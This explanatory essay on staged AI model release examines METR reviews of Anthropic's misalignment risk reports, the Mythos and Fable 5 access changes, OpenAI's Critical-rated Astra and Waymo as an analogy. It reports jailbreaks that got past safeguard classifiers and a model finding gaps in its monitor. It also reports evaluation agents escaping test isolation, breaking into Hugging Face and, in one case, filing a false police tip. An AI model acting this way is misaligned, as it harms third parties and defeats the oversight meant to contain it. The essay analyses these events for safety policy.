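A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still find the argument for it inadequate, as METR did in an earlier review of Anthropic's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in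 Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of tests completed after the model's release, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

In a March review of the same model's potential for sabotage, METR (2026) would have been less confident in Anthropic's conclusion without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. In both cases, part of the evidence came from the release that a gate was supposed to control. This method can work when failures are small and visible, such as a misdirected message, but it does not work for failures that nobody can undo.

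Anthropic's next report, which covered models up to mid-July 2026, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers don't want) from "very low" to "low". The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out an argument in eight claims. The first, an inability argument, is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Another is that Anthropic's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. The overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on such a model being weak or unlikely to exist.

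Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

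This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

A safety case that relies on safeguards also needs evidence that they are running. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A daily check that the classifiers were running would probably have revealed this, but tests of their accuracy would not have.

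### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers can judge only the evidence they are shown. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for a pilot study, which METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review.

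A developer's right to redact still limits what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust its judgment. A second opinion would be most useful where evidence is open to several interpretations, as much of the redacted evidence was.

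Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Cotra, who has worked on METR investigations, wants evaluators to produce and publish new evidence that other scientists can interpret for themselves.

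Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges dismisses the arrangement too completely, because METR has already published findings that are awkward for Anthropic. But Gyges is right that the company still decides whether to relax a limit, even though embedded evaluators can improve the evidence and expose a bad decision.

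### When the next model is stronger

For at least a year, METR's agreement with Anthropic's risk assessments had depended partly on the models' limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already gave the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 as one reason for agreeing. An argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm can be sound for the model under review, but its successors are designed to be more capable, so each new release weakens the argument.

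The loss can be sudden. The model in the earlier example, which finds a gap in its monitor in 0.1% of attempts, has a 9.5% chance of finding one in 100 attempts. If its successor succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance rises to 63%. No one could predict this increase from the old model's clean record, and Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument.

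While its current model is still weak, a company can test its safeguards against attackers stronger than that model, such as human experts who have AI tools and have read the monitor's code. If the safeguards hold, the company has a control argument with some margin for the successor. The successor should then start under the old limits or tighter ones, because a company that changes the model and loosens its permissions on the same day won't know which change caused a failure.

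A proof about the monitor still holds for a new model because it doesn't depend on what the model can do. The evidence that the real machine matches its mathematical description is weaker for the new model, because a more capable system will search harder for a mismatch. If the only good argument for the current model's safety was that it was too weak to cause harm, the limit should not be relaxed for its successor, even if the current model has a long record without incidents.

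## Staged release in practice

AI companies have released models in stages since 2019, usually without a gate as definite as the one for the report-writing agent. These releases differ in what the company limited, whether a machine could check the limit, what people learned before the next stage, and what led the company to move to that stage.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI built GPT-2, a language model that continues a piece of text, in four sizes. In February 2019 it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce spam and fake news in bulk. It published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

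The limit was exact, since anyone can count parameters, but it measured size rather than harm. OpenAI hadn't set a threshold that would trigger the next release. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers to study how convincing readers found the text and how well software could recognise it. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that its detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output. Waiting longer would have achieved little, because two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a replication of the largest model in August.

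### Mythos Preview for selected defenders

Anthropic had a more specific worry about Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools. The programme's page, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

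*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likens the release of Mythos Preview to that of GPT-2, as another case of a company promoting safety worries while keeping its model from most people. But OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at every stage. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private, so it could still withdraw access.

The limit on users was exact, because a server can check whether a request comes from an approved account. The condition for lifting the limit was vaguer. When Anthropic announced the next model, it recalled that it had hoped to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", a phrase that specifies no failure rate or test.

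In the first weeks, Anthropic learned more about defenders than about safeguards. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 22 May update, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

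Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

None of this showed whether safeguards would stop misuse by the public, because the partners had joined to defend their own software and had little reason to attack a safeguard. Evidence for the next step had to come from separate tests.

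The restriction's value also depended on how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack.

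Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's practical advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity.

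Some sceptics compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the version the partners received. A gate's specification therefore has to include the exact model version that the evidence covers.

### Fable 5 opens, closes and reopens

Access to this class of model then changed five times in a month:

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|
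| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview | Anthropic considered a general release too dangerous |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Anthropic expanded the programme |
| 9 June | Everyone, to Fable 5; Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 | Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough |
| 12 June | Nobody, for either new model | The US government issued an order |
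| 26 June | Some US organisations, to Mythos 5 | The government approved it |
| 1 July | Everyone, to Fable 5 | The government had lifted the order |

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, it declared them robust enough for general release. It seems to have achieved this partly by giving up precision. The 2 June post called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones Anthropic released were deliberately strict and also caught harmless requests.

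According to Anthropic's system card (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. In Fable 5, separate AI classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. They send those requests to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected most requests about biology and chemistry.

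The routing rule is exact once the classifier has labelled a request. But "related to cybersecurity" has no exact definition, so the safeguard is only as reliable as the classifier. The same is true of a policy that relies on software to recognise "sensitive" text.

Anthropic's evidence came from people trying to break the safeguards. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets it to provide a whole class of forbidden help. Anthropic reported that participants in an external bug bounty had found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test before the launch, which suggests that an attacker with more time might succeed.

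Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model. The rule was clear, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut both models off for everyone, much as a default-deny policy blocks any request that lacks a required fact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

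The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to a recall, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

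If those tests are right, the recall removed little danger. But neither Anthropic nor the government had published a measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes one that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it.

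Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags ordinary programming work more often. A persistent attacker can still retry until an attempt succeeds, but Anthropic expects the resulting answers to be too vague to help. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests.

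The two versions have since become permanent tiers. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was open to all, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

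### OpenAI's thresholds and a model rated Critical

OpenAI ties its safeguards to measured capability. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create new ones. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits for them. OpenAI also reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning, which weakened one means of oversight.

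An outside test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched the safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The test therefore measured the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

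*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused Astra about a month before its release because the model triggered safety protocols. On 4 September, ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) described a release to some organisations, limited to defensive uses, with more advanced functions to follow in steps through OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders. On 8 September, WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) reported that the model was arriving in ChatGPT. OpenAI could not have learned much from the first group's experience in four days, so its decision to widen access must have depended on earlier tests.

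Restricting a model to "defensive uses" is not a formal limit, because a defender and an attacker may both ask it to find flaws in the same code. The difference is whether they have permission, which the code doesn't show. One way to handle this is to check who the users are, as Daybreak does.

Another option is to specify what a user may test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model, released on 5 November, that was trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. A scope can be as exact as a list of network addresses. A reference monitor outside the model could enforce that list, whereas training only makes the model less likely to leave it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on whether Astra obeys restrictions, including whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a weakness planted as bait. Such tests are useful, but the model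 may behave differently outside them.

### Driverless cars on a map

Driverless cars come closer to the proposal, because their operating area is a region on a map and people can count their crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened its fully driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, and to everyone in Los Angeles that November. It began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, nearly two years after it started driverless freeway trips with employees.

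If *Z* is the set of permitted roads and *x*ₜ is the car's position at time *t*, the limit is

$$\Box\,(x_t\in Z)$$

A computer can check this safety property continuously. The company also needs outside approval for some stages of release. California, for example, requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering a public service.

By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is far better evidence than any AI company has about its language models, because Waymo can count crashes and miles and compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

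Even 270 million miles of driving provide little evidence about the rarest failures. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so the average human rate would produce only about three deaths over 270 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would leave an upper bound on the death rate of 3 ÷ 270 million, or 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one with no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls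 On The Same Day* (2026).

A closed lane can be on a permitted road, so a car can enter it without leaving *Z*. "Never enter a closed road" is also a safety property, but to enforce it the car has to recognise cones, signs and police vehicles, so the software that recognises them becomes part of the trusted base. The 270 million miles, many of them on city streets, also provide little evidence about freeway construction sites.

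The step back itself worked well. Regulators acted on a near miss without waiting for injuries to rise, and Waymo could return to its previous stage, city streets, while it worked on the problem.

### Broken limits during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staged plans usually treat closed testing of this kind as the safest stage. The stated limit was that the agents would be isolated from the outside world, but its enforcement failed. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

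Anthropic had similar problems. According to its website, it disclosed on 30 July the first three break-ins it had found in its records of test runs. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude had gone past restrictions and acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

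In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay matters for any plan that promises to return to an earlier stage after a failure, because the looser limits stay in force until someone notices the failure.

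Cutting off internet access is much simpler than specifying what an agent may do on each website, but it makes the evaluations less like real use. Finding no problems in them is therefore weaker evidence for releasing an agent that can browse. Anthropic could build realistic copies of websites, as the company with the report-writing agent did with its dummy mailbox, but copying a large part of the web would be expensive, and a capable model might recognise the sites as copies.

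Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most dangerous things it can do. They then depend almost entirely on the barrier around the test to prevent harm, so that barrier needs to be stronger than the limits on a public product.

### Published weights

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order. It could not have done this if it had published the model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the developer. Whoever runs the model can also add or remove a monitor or a token budget. A developer can write limits into a licence but has no technical way to enforce them.

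The safeguards trained into a model are also a weak barrier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. An earlier experiment removed them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's own customisation service. Closed models are vulnerable too if their owners let customers retrain them, but those owners can screen the training data and withdraw the service.

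Publishing a model's weights combines every later stage into one. The developer can no longer narrow the list of users or fix a classifier afterwards. The evidence therefore has to cover the model with its safeguards removed, used by anyone, with all the tools people will later build around it.

Open-weight models also limit how long other developers can hold a capability back. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model in December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap in cybersecurity was larger, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that gap persists, a company that restricts a dangerous hacking ability has about half a year before people can download a model with a comparable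 one.

Gomes argues that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing people towards models and chips that nobody supervises. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden AI tools. These figures show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion outweighs the misuse that restrictions prevent. Gomes would prefer open models on hardware that checks how people use them, which would require attestation and tamper-resistant chips that are still years from wide use.

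### Time for defenders or delayed access

The case for staged release is strongest where defenders could fix their own code. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, that would have let attackers forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website. Maintainers fixed it before the details became public.

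Open-source software did less well. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. Anthropic estimated that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. Even if all 75 patches for serious flaws came in the six weeks after the programme began, the pace was only about 12 a week, and fixing 3,900 at that rate would take more than six years. The pace should have improved, since most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and Anthropic probably missed some patches. But holding the model back for longer would not by itself have fixed the shortage of people to check and repair code.

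The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its results. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but without them outsiders could not verify much of the programme's success.

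The best evidence that restricted access has a drawback comes from Anthropic's own update. In the three weeks after it released a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, customers used the tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. Much of the difference from the restricted programme came from companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteer maintainers. Still, many customers did a great deal of defensive work with the weaker model, while most organisations couldn't use the stronger one. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, but even the expanded programme reached only about 200 organisations.

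Delay also has less value if attackers' tools improve while defenders wait. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, these capabilities would more than triple in the seven months by which IAPS estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones. Defenders who used the whole delay to prepare for Mythos Preview would then face considerably stronger closed models.

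Nobody can count the attacks the restriction prevented. The repairs to Firefox and wolfSSL show the first weeks were valuable, but the backlog suggests the number of people who could fix code soon became the limit. A short restricted stage with money for maintainers therefore looks better than a long one without it. Fable 5 offered another compromise by opening most of the model's abilities to everyone while keeping the most dangerous ones restricted.

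### How competition shortens stages

A restricted stage protects the public only until someone else offers the same ability with fewer limits. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

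OpenAI took almost nine months to publish all four sizes of GPT-2. Nine weeks passed between the release of Mythos Preview and the public release of its successor with safeguards, and Astra reached ChatGPT a few days after its first users got access. These periods aren't strictly comparable because the companies limited different things. Still, a stage of a few days is too short to provide the weeks of incident-free use that METR partly relied on in one of its reviews.

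Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad, and planned to narrow them later. The safeguards sent most of biologists' questions to the weaker model. Accepting overly broad safeguards seems a better way to save time than accepting ones that miss more attacks, but a rival with narrower safeguards could win over the frustrated customers. Each company therefore has a reason to loosen its classifiers before it has evidence that doing so is safe.

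Few companies have anyone with a clear duty to resist that pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Other dangerous industries use such roles partly to keep commercial interests from overriding safety. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clearly explaining why.

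Regulation could require every developer to complete the same minimum stage before broad release. After the June recall, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such a US law would stop American companies from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests, but it would not bind a foreign developer that publishes its models' weights.
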